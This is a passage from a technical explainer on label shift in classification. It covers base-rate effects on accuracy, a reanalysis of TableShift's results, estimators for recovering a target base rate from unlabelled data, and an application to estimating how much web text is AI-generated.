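| F1 score (harmonic mean of precision and TPR) | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Average error of the predicted chance of illness | 0 points | 21 points |

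Accuracy and precision move in opposite directions, so whether the rule got worse at the outbreak clinic depends on the metric. The last row measures calibration. For patients who cough and for patients who don't, it compares the chance of illness estimated from the source clinic's data with the share who are ill.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a formal test for whether a metric depends on the base rate. A metric passes if multiplying all the counts for one true class in a confusion matrix by any positive number leaves the metric unchanged. Accuracy fails, and so does macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which researchers often choose because their classes are unbalanced. Macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy for a yes/no label, passes.

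The choice matters most when people compare test sets. *Mind your prevalence!* warns that comparing base-rate-dependent metrics across test sets with different base rates can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommends metrics that correct for the difference, such as balanced accuracy. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* recommends reporting both the raw metrics and versions adjusted to the setting where people will use the model, along with the assumptions behind the adjustment.

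A model's balanced accuracy and AUROC are stable only while p(x|y) stays fixed, so if either falls between domains by more than chance would explain, something other than the base rate has changed.

### TableShift's correlations

Gardner and colleagues ran 19 methods on TableShift. Four were standard, including the tree-based programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and five were neural networks designed for tables. The other ten aim to make models more robust to shifts, but some of these could not run on every task because they need several training domains. For each method and task, Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings, kept the one most accurate on held-out source data, and measured its accuracy on the ID and OOD test sets.

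Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model's ID accuracy is likely to improve its OOD accuracy too. They note that this agrees with earlier work on images, such as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which found precise linear trends on several datasets and their shifts.

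The linear trends in *Accuracy on the Line* are across many models on one shift at a time, while the correlation of 0.81 is across 15 tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Tasks with rare positives, such as Unemployment, give high accuracy in both domains, and tasks with more balanced labels give lower accuracy in both. Base rates alone can produce a correlation this large. A classifier that always predicts the source's more common label has a correlation of 0.84 between its ID and OOD accuracy across the 15 tasks.

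Within a single task, the model that is more accurate in the source can be less accurate in the target. On the home-equity credit task (FICO HELOC), XGBoost's accuracy was 74.5% in the source and 43.1% in the target, while CatBoost's was 72.7% in the source and 58.2% in the target.

Gardner and colleagues then compared the size of the shift gap with their measure of label shift, Δ_y. They report a correlation of 0.70, 0.71 or 0.73 in different parts of the paper. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight line accounts for, so Δ_y accounts for about half of the variation in gaps.

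Gardner and colleagues also built measures of covariate shift and concept shift, and found no clear relation between either of them and the gap. This is only weak evidence that those shifts don't matter, because both measures have problems. The covariate measure estimates how far one dataset would have to move to match the other. Its values are above 56 billion for the two intensive-care tasks and below 50,000 for each of the other 13, so a correlation with it mostly compares those two tasks with the rest. The concept measure trains a neural network on the source and compares its internal activations on cases from the two domains. It doesn't use the target's labels, so it cannot detect a change in p(y|x). The two measures also correlate at 0.99, which suggests that they capture much the same thing.

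Gardner and colleagues describe all three measures as approximations. Base rates are much easier to estimate than a difference between two distributions with dozens of features. Label shift could therefore have explained the loss of accuracy better than the other two kinds of shift partly because its measure is the only good one.

### The claim that two numbers explain 99% of OOD accuracy

Gardner and colleagues used a linear regression to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and Δ_y. They report an R² of 0.993 in one place and 0.996 in another, and interpret this as explaining 99% of the variance.

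R² is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's total squared error to that of a simple baseline, so a perfect formula scores 1. The baseline is normally the mean, which here means guessing the average OOD accuracy for every task. But some software uses zero as the baseline if the regression has no intercept (the constant term in the formula). According to its documentation, statsmodels, a widely used Python library for statistics, does this.

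The choice of baseline makes a huge difference here. A least-squares fit to the 15 published XGBoost results, with Δ_y recalculated from the published base rates, gives roughly

OOD accuracy = 0.01 + 0.92 × ID accuracy − 1.42 × Δ_y

This formula has an R² of 0.77 when variation is measured from the mean and 0.99 when it is measured from zero. A fit to the CatBoost results gives 0.74 and 0.99.

An R² measured from zero is almost bound to be high, because nearly all the accuracies are well above zero. Predicting XGBoost's average OOD accuracy, 75.7%, for every task gives an R² of 0.96. Predicting that every task's OOD accuracy equals its ID accuracy gives 0.97, but only 0.20 when R² is measured from the mean.

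Gardner and colleagues don't say whether their regression had an intercept, and the README of the benchmark's public code repository, mlfoundations' *TableShift* (2023), doesn't mention the regression. The recalculation also uses one method at a time, whereas the published figures cover all of them. An R² measured from zero is therefore the likely but unconfirmed explanation for the 99%.

The recalculated R² of 0.77 still indicates a fairly close relation. ID accuracy alone gives an R² of 0.58 for XGBoost, so adding Δ_y helps. But the formula does badly on three of the four tasks with the largest label shifts, and those three account for more than 90% of its squared error. It predicts too high an accuracy for ASSISTments (78%, against an actual 59%) and the home-equity task (56%, against 43%), and too low an accuracy for Public Health Insurance (51%, against XGBoost's 66%).

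Δ_y correlates less strongly with the accuracy gap than |Δ| does, partly because squaring the difference in base rates exaggerates the largest shifts. For XGBoost, the size of the gap has a correlation of 0.77 with |Δ| and 0.67 with Δ_y.

### What the base rate could have cost on each task

The limits derived above say more about individual tasks than a correlation can. The table gives XGBoost's published accuracies, the gap between them, and |Δ|. The last column is the most that XGBoost could have lost if only the base rate had changed, which is |Δ| × e/m, using its error rate in the source. (The gap of about −6 points mentioned earlier for Hospital Readmission was LightGBM's.)

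| Task | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Shift gap (points) | Absolute Δ (points) | Largest loss from the base rate alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 93.0% | 59.1% | −33.9 | 25.8 | 5.9 |
| FICO HELOC | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Public Health Insurance | 80.5% | 66.1% | −14.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| College Scorecard | 94.2% | 83.0% | −11.2 | 18.4 | 8.4 |
| Hypertension | 67.1% | 58.8% | −8.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
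| Sepsis | 98.8% | 92.5% | −6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Childhood Lead | 97.1% | 92.0% | −5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Voting | 89.8% | 85.1% | −4.7 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Hospital Readmission | 65.1% | 60.5% | −4.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 87.7% | 83.2% | −4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| ICU Hospital Mortality | 92.7% | 88.2% | −4.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| ICU Length of Stay | 71.0% | 66.9% | −4.1 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Income | 82.1% | 79.2% | −2.9 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
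| Food Stamps | 84.4% | 82.0% | −2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | 97.3% | 96.1% | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

On 11 of the 15 tasks, the gap is within the limit in the last column, so a change in the base rate could have produced all of it. The gap exceeds the limit by 2.1 points on Voting and 1.2 points on ICU Hospital Mortality. Sampling error could explain both excesses, because the source test sets have only 520 and 890 cases respectively. The gap exceeds the limit by 2.8 points on College Scorecard, which is probably too much for sampling error to explain, and by 28 points on ASSISTments.

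A gap within the limit doesn't show that the base-rate difference caused it. Showing that would require the model's TPR and TNR in each domain, and the published results give only accuracy. But the two accuracies and two base rates determine what the TPR and TNR would have to be under pure label shift. For Public Health Insurance, XGBoost would have to have a TPR of about 53% and a TNR of about 88%. Those rates are believable for a task where 22% of source cases are positive, so label shift could account for the whole gap. However, the target consists of people with disabilities, who are likely to differ from the source population in many other ways that could also have raised or lowered accuracy.

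### Gaps that are plain arithmetic

On three tasks in the table (Childhood Lead, Sepsis and FICO HELOC), XGBoost's gap is exactly |Δ|. In Childhood Lead, high lead levels occur in 2.9% of the source test set and 8.0% of the target test set. A program that answers "no" for every child is therefore right 97.1% of the time in the source and 92.0% in the target, which match XGBoost's scores to one decimal place. All 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran on this task got the same pair of scores.

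On 12 of the 15 tasks, at least one method matches the majority-class scores exactly. The exceptions are ASSISTments, College Scorecard and Income. On Sepsis, 11 of the 12 methods scored 98.8% on the source data and 92.5% on the target data, the accuracies of answering "no" for every hour of every patient's stay. On ICU Hospital Mortality, 11 of 17 methods also matched the accuracies of always answering "no", 91.5% and 87.6%, though XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost did better. On FICO HELOC, eight of 12 did the same, scoring 74.5% and 43.1%. Because 56.9% of the target cases in FICO HELOC are positive, always answering "no" is wrong for most of them.

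A classifier that always answers "no" has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1 in any domain, even if p(x|y) has changed completely. Its accuracy gap is therefore always −Δ, so the base-rate difference explains all of it. A nonzero gap proves that the base rates differ but gives no information about whether the features shifted. It also doesn't show that the model broke down in the target, since the model detected no positive cases in the source either.

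Matching accuracies could be a coincidence, since a model might make a few correct "yes" predictions and an equal number of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy distinguishes these cases, because a classifier that gives every case the same label always scores exactly 50%. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for adjusting tabular models to new data, reports balanced accuracy on six of the TableShift tasks. On Childhood Lead, its XGBoost, CatBoost, random forest and logistic regression models all scored 50.0%, with no variation over three runs. Their macro F1 was 47.9%, the same score a classifier gets by always answering "no" when 8% of cases are positive.

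The features do carry some information about lead levels. In the same comparison, a simple method that labels each child by the most similar children in the training data had a balanced accuracy of 57.6%. The tree-based models lost no accuracy by not using this information. Answering "yes" improves expected accuracy only if the chance of a positive is above 50%, and when a condition affects 3% of cases, the chance for a child with several risk factors might be 15%.

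Accuracy can hide the same tendency in newer models. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. On nine datasets from TableShift and a similar benchmark, WhyShift, the network was competitive on accuracy and AUROC but did significantly worse than tree-based models on balanced accuracy and F1. They attribute this to a bias towards majority classes. A model with a good AUROC and a poor balanced accuracy often ranks cases well but uses the wrong threshold. By the gap formula, its accuracy is especially sensitive to label shift, because its TPR and TNR are far apart.

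### ASSISTments

In the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether students answer correctly, the share of correct answers falls by 25.8 points from source to target, but XGBoost's accuracy falls by 33.9 points. The other ten methods that Gardner and colleagues ran lost between 34 and 38 points. Label shift alone can't reduce accuracy by more than the change in the base rate, so something else must have changed too.

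By the tighter limit, the base-rate difference explains less than a fifth of the loss. Incorrect answers made up 30.5% of the source cases, and XGBoost misclassified 7.0% of all source cases. If all its errors fell on incorrect answers, its TPR would be 100% and its TNR 77%, and a 25.8-point fall in the base rate would lower its accuracy by 5.9 points. If they all fell on correct answers, its accuracy would have risen by 2.6 points. At least 28 of the 34 points therefore reflect a lower TPR or TNR in the new schools.

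The difference in base rates accounts for less than a fifth of the accuracy gap on ASSISTments. But ASSISTments has the third-largest label shift in the benchmark and the largest accuracy gap, so it strengthens the correlation between the two and, in a scatter plot, looks like good evidence that label shift reduces accuracy.

### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

Kim and colleagues cite TableShift for the claim that label shift is a "primary cause" of lost accuracy in tabular data. But in an appendix to TableShift, Gardner and colleagues write that their measures "cannot provide direct evidence" that any type of shift is or isn't causing changes in performance.

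The correlation of 0.71 between Δ_y and the gap is based on hundreds of combinations of method and task, but Δ_y has only 15 values, one for each task. Methods also tend to have similar gaps on the same task, so the effective sample is close to 15. With 15 independent points, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The correlation also depends heavily on a few tasks. For XGBoost, removing the five tasks with the largest label shifts lowers it from 0.67 to 0.39.

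Gardner and colleagues kept only shifts that lowered accuracy, so their benchmark leaves out shifts towards less evenly mixed labels, for which the gap formula predicts that accuracy will often rise. Δ_y has no sign, so it would be the same for a shift in either direction. It might therefore predict lost accuracy much less well in a random sample of real shifts.

Finally, different kinds of shift tend to occur together. Schools with weaker students may also use the software differently, and people with disabilities differ from others in more than their insurance. Domains with a large Δ between them may differ greatly in every respect, in which case label shift would predict the loss of accuracy without causing much of it.

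For a single model and a labelled target test set, one can easily check how much of the accuracy loss the base-rate difference explains by calculating the model's TPR and TNR in the target and combining them using the source's base rate. The result is the accuracy the model would have in the target if the mix of labels had stayed the same. Any remaining gap from the source accuracy must come from changes in how well the model handles each class. For a model that always answers "no" on Childhood Lead, no gap would remain.

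## How can the base rate of a new domain be estimated without labels?

Measuring how much accuracy a model has lost because of a base-rate difference requires labelled cases from the target domain, and often there are none. The clinic in the pneumonia story can still estimate its January base rate from the share of new X-rays that its detector flags, as long as it knows the detector's TPR and FPR and both are the same in January as before, which is true under pure label shift.

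### Correcting the share of flagged cases

In a toy population, 20% of source patients are ill (π_S = 0.2), and a classifier has the same TPR (0.8) and FPR (0.1) as the cough rule. It flags 24% of source patients: 16% who are ill and 8% who are healthy. In the target domain it flags 45%.

The simplest estimate of the target base rate is the share of patients the classifier flags, which is 45%. Quantification researchers call this method "classify and count". The estimate is usually wrong, because some flagged patients are healthy and some ill patients are not flagged. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains that the classifier's bias carries over to the estimate, which is too high when false positives outnumber false negatives. In the toy population, the estimate is too high when fewer than a third of patients are ill and too low when more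 than a third are.

The correction starts from what makes up the flagged share, q:

q = π_T · TPR + (1 − π_T) · FPR

The only unknown is π_T, so we can solve for it:

π_T = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the toy population this gives (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5, so half of the target patients are ill. The base rate rose by 30 percentage points but the flagged share rose by only 21, because a change of Δ in the base rate changes the flagged share by Δ × (TPR − FPR).

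The formula also supports the suspicion that more than 5% of the January patients have pneumonia. Suppose the detector catches half of all cases. If it flags 0.1% of patients when 0.1% are ill, its FPR must be about 0.05%. If it flags 5% of the January patients, the estimated base rate is nearly 10%.

Researchers in three fields arrived at this formula. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. In quantification it is called "adjusted count", the term used by George Forman, who named the field in 2005. In machine learning it is called black box shift estimation, from the 2018 paper by Lipton and colleagues, who learned of the earlier versions only after submitting it.

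Lipton and colleagues write it for any number of classes. Their unknowns are the weights w, the ratio of the target base rate to the source base rate for each class. Each kind of prediction gives one equation, and the coefficients are the shares of source cases in each cell of the confusion matrix. For the toy population the equations are

0.16 w_ill + 0.08 w_healthy = 0.45 (flagged)

0.04 w_ill + 0.72 w_healthy = 0.55 (not flagged)

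The solution is w_ill = 2.5 and w_healthy = 0.625. Multiplying these by the source base rates of 0.2 and 0.8 gives an estimated base rate of 50% for each class in the new domain. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and it works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether the base rate has changed. Under pure label shift, if the equations have a unique solution, the base rate has changed if and only if the flagged share has. One can therefore compare the two flagged shares, 24% and 45%, using an ordinary test for two proportions. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues' test did nearly as well as one that used the true labels.

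### The standard error

The estimate combines three quantities that all come from samples: the flagged share among n unlabelled target cases, the TPR among n₁ positive source cases and the FPR among n₀ negative ones. The source cases must be ones the classifier did not train on, or its error rates will look too good. A first-order approximation gives

SE = 1/(TPR − FPR) × √( q(1 − q)/n + π_T² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − π_T)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

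With 1,000 unlabelled target patients and 1,000 labelled source patients, of whom 200 are ill, the standard error of the estimated base rate is 3.1 points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 44% to 56%. Labelling about 260 target patients would give the same precision. Even with millions of unlabelled patients, the standard error would not fall below 2.2 points, because the TPR is estimated from only 200 ill source patients.

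The estimate becomes less reliable as TPR − FPR shrinks, because the estimator divides by that difference. The table shows the effect of lowering the TPR while keeping the FPR at 0.1, the true target base rate at 50% and the sample sizes as above.

| TPR | Share of target patients flagged | Standard error of the estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 3 points |
| 0.50 | 30% | 6 points |
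| 0.30 | 20% | 11 points |
| 0.15 | 12.5% | 34 points |
| 0.10 | 10% | no estimate possible |

When the TPR equals the FPR, the classifier flags the same share of patients whatever the base rate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens when a classifier always answers "no", so one couldn't estimate the target's base rate by counting the yes/no answers of the models that Gardner and colleagues trained for Childhood Lead.

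Such a model may still rank cases usefully, and lowering the threshold can then restore a gap between the TPR and the FPR. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* describes several of Forman's rules for choosing a threshold. One picks the threshold with the largest TPR − FPR. Another, Median Sweep, computes the estimate at many thresholds and takes the median.

Sampling error can also push the estimate below 0 or above 1. If the toy classifier flagged only 7% of target patients, the formula would give −4%. The usual remedy is to clip the estimate to 0 or 1.

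Treating the estimate as exact causes errors in later steps that use it. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show this for conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate. When they estimated the weights from 100 labelled source cases and 100 unlabelled target cases, the sets contained the true label much less often than the chosen 90%, even though the weights were right on average.

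Their remedy is a range for each weight that is valid at any sample size. They put a confidence interval around every cell of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight consistent with those intervals. They prove that the resulting ranges are never wider than those of an earlier method that solves the equations with intervals in place of numbers.

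The guarantee makes the interval much wider, because the construction allows every quantity to be at its worst at the same time. For the toy population, with normal approximations for the individual intervals, it gives a base rate between roughly 34% and 72%, while the standard error gives 44% to 56%. A common compromise is the bootstrap, which *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) includes in a comparison of interval methods. It redraws the labelled and unlabelled samples 1,000 times with replacement, repeats the estimate each time and takes the range of the middle 90% of the results.

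### The expectation-maximisation method

Counting flags discards information, because a patient with a score of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99. The method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses the predicted probabilities themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimation when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It has four steps:

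1. Start by assuming that the target base rate equals the source base rate.
2. Adjust every target case's predicted probability to the assumed base rate, using Bayes' theorem.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities. The average is the new assumed base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

In the toy population, a calibrated classifier assigns a 67% chance of illness to flagged patients (160 of 240) and a 5% chance to the others (40 of 760). With 45% of target patients flagged, the rounds go as follows.

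| Round | Assumed base rate | Chance of illness if flagged | Chance of illness if not flagged | Average over target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 3 | 41% | 85% | 14% | 46% |
| 4 | 46% | 87% | 16% | 48% |
| Final | 50% | 89% | 18% | 50% |

The first average is too low because the unadjusted probabilities are still based on 20% of patients being ill. Each round removes part of that error. The final value is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the base rate under which the observed scores are most probable. It matches the confusion-matrix estimate here because the classifier has only two possible scores. When scores vary more, EM can use the differences between them and is often more precise.

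### Correcting a single prediction

Step 2 is also the way to correct an individual prediction once the new base rate is known. It multiplies the odds by the change in the base-rate odds, so in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), it becomes an addition:

log-odds in target = log-odds in source + log-odds of π_T − log-odds of π_S

Suppose a finer-grained classifier gives a patient a score of 0.40, and the base rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The log-odds of 0.40 are −0.41. The log-odds of the base rate rise from −1.39 to 0, so we add 1.39 and get 0.98, a probability of about 0.73. The patient is now more likely to be ill than healthy.

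The correction adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. For yes/no decisions, it amounts to moving the threshold. An adjusted probability of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.2, so the diagnosis changes only for patients who scored between 0.2 and 0.5. The toy classifier gives no patient a score in that range, so correction makes its probabilities accurate in the target without changing any decisions.

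*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports that correcting classifiers raised accuracy slightly under extreme simulated shifts and made no significant difference under milder ones. Under the extreme shifts, correction also greatly lowered average recall, the mean TPR over all classes. The corrected model predicted the rare classes less often, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more true cases.

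### Why calibration matters

EM assumes that the classifier's scores are true probabilities in the source domain. Suppose the toy classifier gave flagged patients a score of 0.39 instead of 0.67, and the others 0.14 instead of 0.05. Its average score in the source would still be 20%, so checking the average would not reveal the error. EM would also correctly return 20% on new patients from the source domain. But in the target, where the true base rate is 50%, it would return 94%. The scores understate how strongly a flag indicates illness, so EM has to raise its estimate much further to account for the number of flags.

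Scores that are too extreme distort the estimate less. With scores of 0.80 for flagged patients and 0.01 for the others, EM returns 43%. The confusion-matrix estimator gives 50% in all these cases, because it uses only whether each patient was flagged and corrects for the measured error rates.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* finds a similar pattern in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. EM's estimates got worse as calibration did, and underconfident scores, which are too close to the average, hurt most. The estimates were still much closer to the truth than the uncorrected base rate was. This isn't guaranteed, since in the toy population EM's estimate of 94% is further from the true base rate of 50% than the uncorrected 20% is.

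The same study tries EM on models that were not trained on the task and so have no training base rate. In place of that rate, it uses the model's average prediction on a sample of unlabelled cases. One of these models is Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for whatever options the user lists. Under simulated label shift, EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks where its initial error was highest (9.5 and 27.9 points). On the other three tasks the change was not statistically significant, and recalibration with labelled data helped far more than EM.

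The proofs in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) support a related conclusion, that calibration matters far more than knowing the true source base rate. If a developer trained the toy classifier on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, its scores would be 0.89 and 0.18, which are calibrated for a base rate of 50% but not for the source clinic's true base rate of 20%. EM would still find the target's base rate if it started from 50%, but it would give the wrong answer if it started from 20%.

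### Regularised estimation for small samples

The confusion-matrix estimator does not need calibrated scores, but it can be very inaccurate when labelled data are scarce. With only 20 labelled source patients, four of them ill, the toy classifier might happen to catch two of the four ill patients and flag three of the 16 healthy ones, which would give an estimated target base rate of 84%.

*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, RLLS, that deals with this in two steps. It first looks for weights that fit the equations of Lipton and colleagues, with a penalty that grows as the weights move away from 1, the value for no shift. The penalty is larger when the source data determine the confusion matrix less precisely. The method then multiplies the estimated shift by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the toy population,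 λ = 0.5 would turn an estimate of 50% into 35%, halfway back to the source base rate.

Their rule for choosing λ either applies the estimated shift in full or ignores it, depending on the quality of the classifier, the sample sizes and the largest shift the user wants to guard against. The following figures are for the toy classifier with 1,000 labelled source patients and, like their rule, ignore constants and logarithms. To guard against a rise from 20% to 50%, the user should apply the estimate once there are about 28 unlabelled target patients. For a rise to 25%, the threshold is about 1,000. When the shift is small and the data are few, ignoring the shift is safer than correcting for it with a noisy estimate.

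Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For large shifts and large target samples, its weight estimates had about a tenth of the error of earlier methods. For small target samples, applying the weights only partially improved accuracy by at least 10% compared with applying them fully or not at all.

### How the estimators compare

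*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* compares RLLS and EM with a newer method, LEIP. LEIP first counts the predicted labels of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, adjusts each prediction to the class shares counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. Finally, it adjusts all the predictions again using the resulting shares and counts their labels. Because LEIP uses only each case's top label, it needs a weaker form of calibration than EM.

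The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10, in thousandths, averaged over 50 simulated shifts, with 2,500 labelled validation images. Under an extreme shift, a few classes make up most of the target data. Bias-corrected temperature scaling and vector scaling both recalibrate a classifier and can correct a tendency to favour particular classes.

| Method | Extreme shift, no recalibration | Extreme shift, temperature scaling with bias correction | Extreme shift, vector scaling | Moderate shift, no recalibration | Moderate shift, temperature scaling with bias correction | Moderate shift, vector scaling |
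|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 50.1 | – | – | 9.2 | – | – |
| RLLS | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| LEIP | 12.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

RLLS is the most accurate method without recalibration. With recalibration, EM is more accurate than RLLS, and LEIP is slightly more accurate than EM. Which method to use therefore depends on whether there are enough labelled source cases to recalibrate well.

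LEIP works well when a classifier is right about nearly all of its confident cases, as on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its advantage may not carry over to harder problems, such as those in medicine or credit scoring, where many cases are ambiguous. On the toy population, LEIP would return 45%, the same as classify and count, because adjusting the probabilities changes no patient's most likely label.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* is a broader comparison, with 24 methods, 40 datasets and over five million runs. No method was best in every setting. For yes/no labels, Median Sweep and DyS were among the best. DyS bins the classifier's scores and finds the mixture of positive and negative cases that best reproduces the target's histogram. For labels with more than two classes, EM was among the best, and tuning the underlying classifiers improved it considerably. Such tuning made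 little difference for yes/no labels.

### When p(x|y) changes too

Nearly all of these comparisons simulate pure label shift. The usual protocol, which Forman proposed, resamples a labelled dataset so that the share of positives varies from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. González and colleagues also simulated covariate shift and concept shift. Many methods that worked well under label shift failed under the other kinds, and no method they tested worked under every kind.

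For the confusion-matrix estimator the error is easy to calculate. If the target's true rates are TPR_T and FPR_T, the estimate is wrong by

[ π_T · (TPR_T − TPR) + (1 − π_T) · (FPR_T − FPR) ] / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the toy population's base rate stays at 20% but the FPR rises from 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps because a cold is going round and people without the disease cough more. The classifier then flags 32% of patients, and the estimated base rate is 31%, which is 11 points too high. Collecting more patients would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

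Changes of this size do occur. The chest X-ray software's specificity for atelectasis ranged from 81% at the worst centre to 100% at the best. A hospital that assumed a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%, when its real specificity was 81%, would estimate a base rate of about 30% even if none of its patients had the condition.

Small departures from label shift are less of a problem. Lecestre bounds the error of EM's maximum-likelihood estimate when some of the target data comes from neither class, such as X-rays of the wrong body part. The squared error grows at most in proportion to the share of such cases, whatever they look like. With two classes and 1,000 target cases, the bound for clean data contains a term of about 1.2%. Contamination well below 1.2% therefore adds little to the bound, while 5% would dominate it.

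Some researchers replace the label shift assumption. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends EM to a setting in which label shift and covariate shift happen together, each through its own factor. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that holds fixed the share of positives at each score, and keeps those shares current with freshly labelled content. Holding the shares fixed would turn the toy population's 45% into 33%.

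If labelled outcomes arrive later, they can confirm or refute a correction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a test for this that users can check after every new outcome, without fixing the sample size in advance.

### AI-generated text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate the share of web pages that contain text AI wrote or edited, which is the base rate in this case. Nobody can label such pages reliably by hand, so the researchers ran detectors over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. The base rate was close to zero at the start.

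They set their main detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on human-written benchmark texts. Then they measured the FPR on 30 web snapshots from before 2022, when AI-written pages were so rare that nearly every flag had to be false. The FPR was 4.5% on pages only in English and 28.5% on bilingual pages. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. They also ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

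With the benchmark FPR of 1% and the TPR of 72.5% that the detector achieved on fully AI-generated English benchmark texts, the confusion-matrix formula converts a flagged share of 28.5% into a base rate of 38%. A researcher would have concluded that over a third of bilingual pages contained AI text before ChatGPT existed. Visokay and colleagues instead estimate the FPR separately by language, page length, type of website and how well connected the site is. They correct each group of pages with its own rate, then weight the results by the number of pages in each group.

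The TPR is harder to estimate, because there is no collection of web pages known to contain AI text. The study took it from benchmarks, on which the main detector caught between 66% and 100% of English texts with any AI involvement. In a hypothetical group with an FPR of 4.5% in which the detector flags 30% of pages, the base rate would be 41% if the TPR is 66% and 27% if it is 100%. The study left out a benchmark that the detector had trained on. Including it would have raised the detector's measured TPR on fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by roughly a fifth.

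The TPR may also change, since newer AI models write differently from those in the benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues let both error rates change once after 2021. They acknowledge that the data cannot separate a change in the TPR from a change in the base rate, so they rely on a prior assumption about how far the TPR is likely to move.

They also ran a second detector, on English pages only. It caught 72.7% of fully AI-generated texts on one benchmark, but on the web its TPR − FPR was between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the group of pages. By the standard-error formula, a detector with a difference that small gives almost no information about the base rate, so the estimates rely mainly on the first detector.

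An estimated 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The overall interval is narrow given how much the study's benchmarks disagree about the TPR, and its reliability depends on the assumptions about how the detectors behave on real pages. Two known errors push the estimate down. The model counts any AI text in the early snapshots as a false alarm. It also gives too much weight to detectors agreeing that a page is human, because they tend to miss the same AI pages.

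## How can label shift be told apart from covariate shift?

The estimators that recover a base rate from unlabelled data assume pure label shift, but a difference in base rates does not show that this assumption holds, because covariate shift usually changes the base rate too. At the clinic that specialised in coughs, 25% of patients were ill, compared with 10% at the source clinic, although a patient with a cough was equally likely to be ill at both. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out pure label shift but can hardly ever rule out covariate shift, so deciding between the two usually requires some labels from the target domain.

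### One flagged share, two base rates

In the toy population, 20% of source patients are ill, and the classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. It flags 24% of all source patients and 45% of all target patients. Suppose the flag is the only recorded feature.

Under pure label shift, the TPR and FPR stay the same in the target, so if 45% of patients there are flagged, the base rate is 50%. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness given the flag result stays the same instead, at 67% for flagged patients and 5% for the others, so the base rate is 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 33%. The table compares the two cases.

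| | Source | Target under pure label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 24% | 45% | 45% |
| Base rate | 20% | 50% | 33% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% | 82% |

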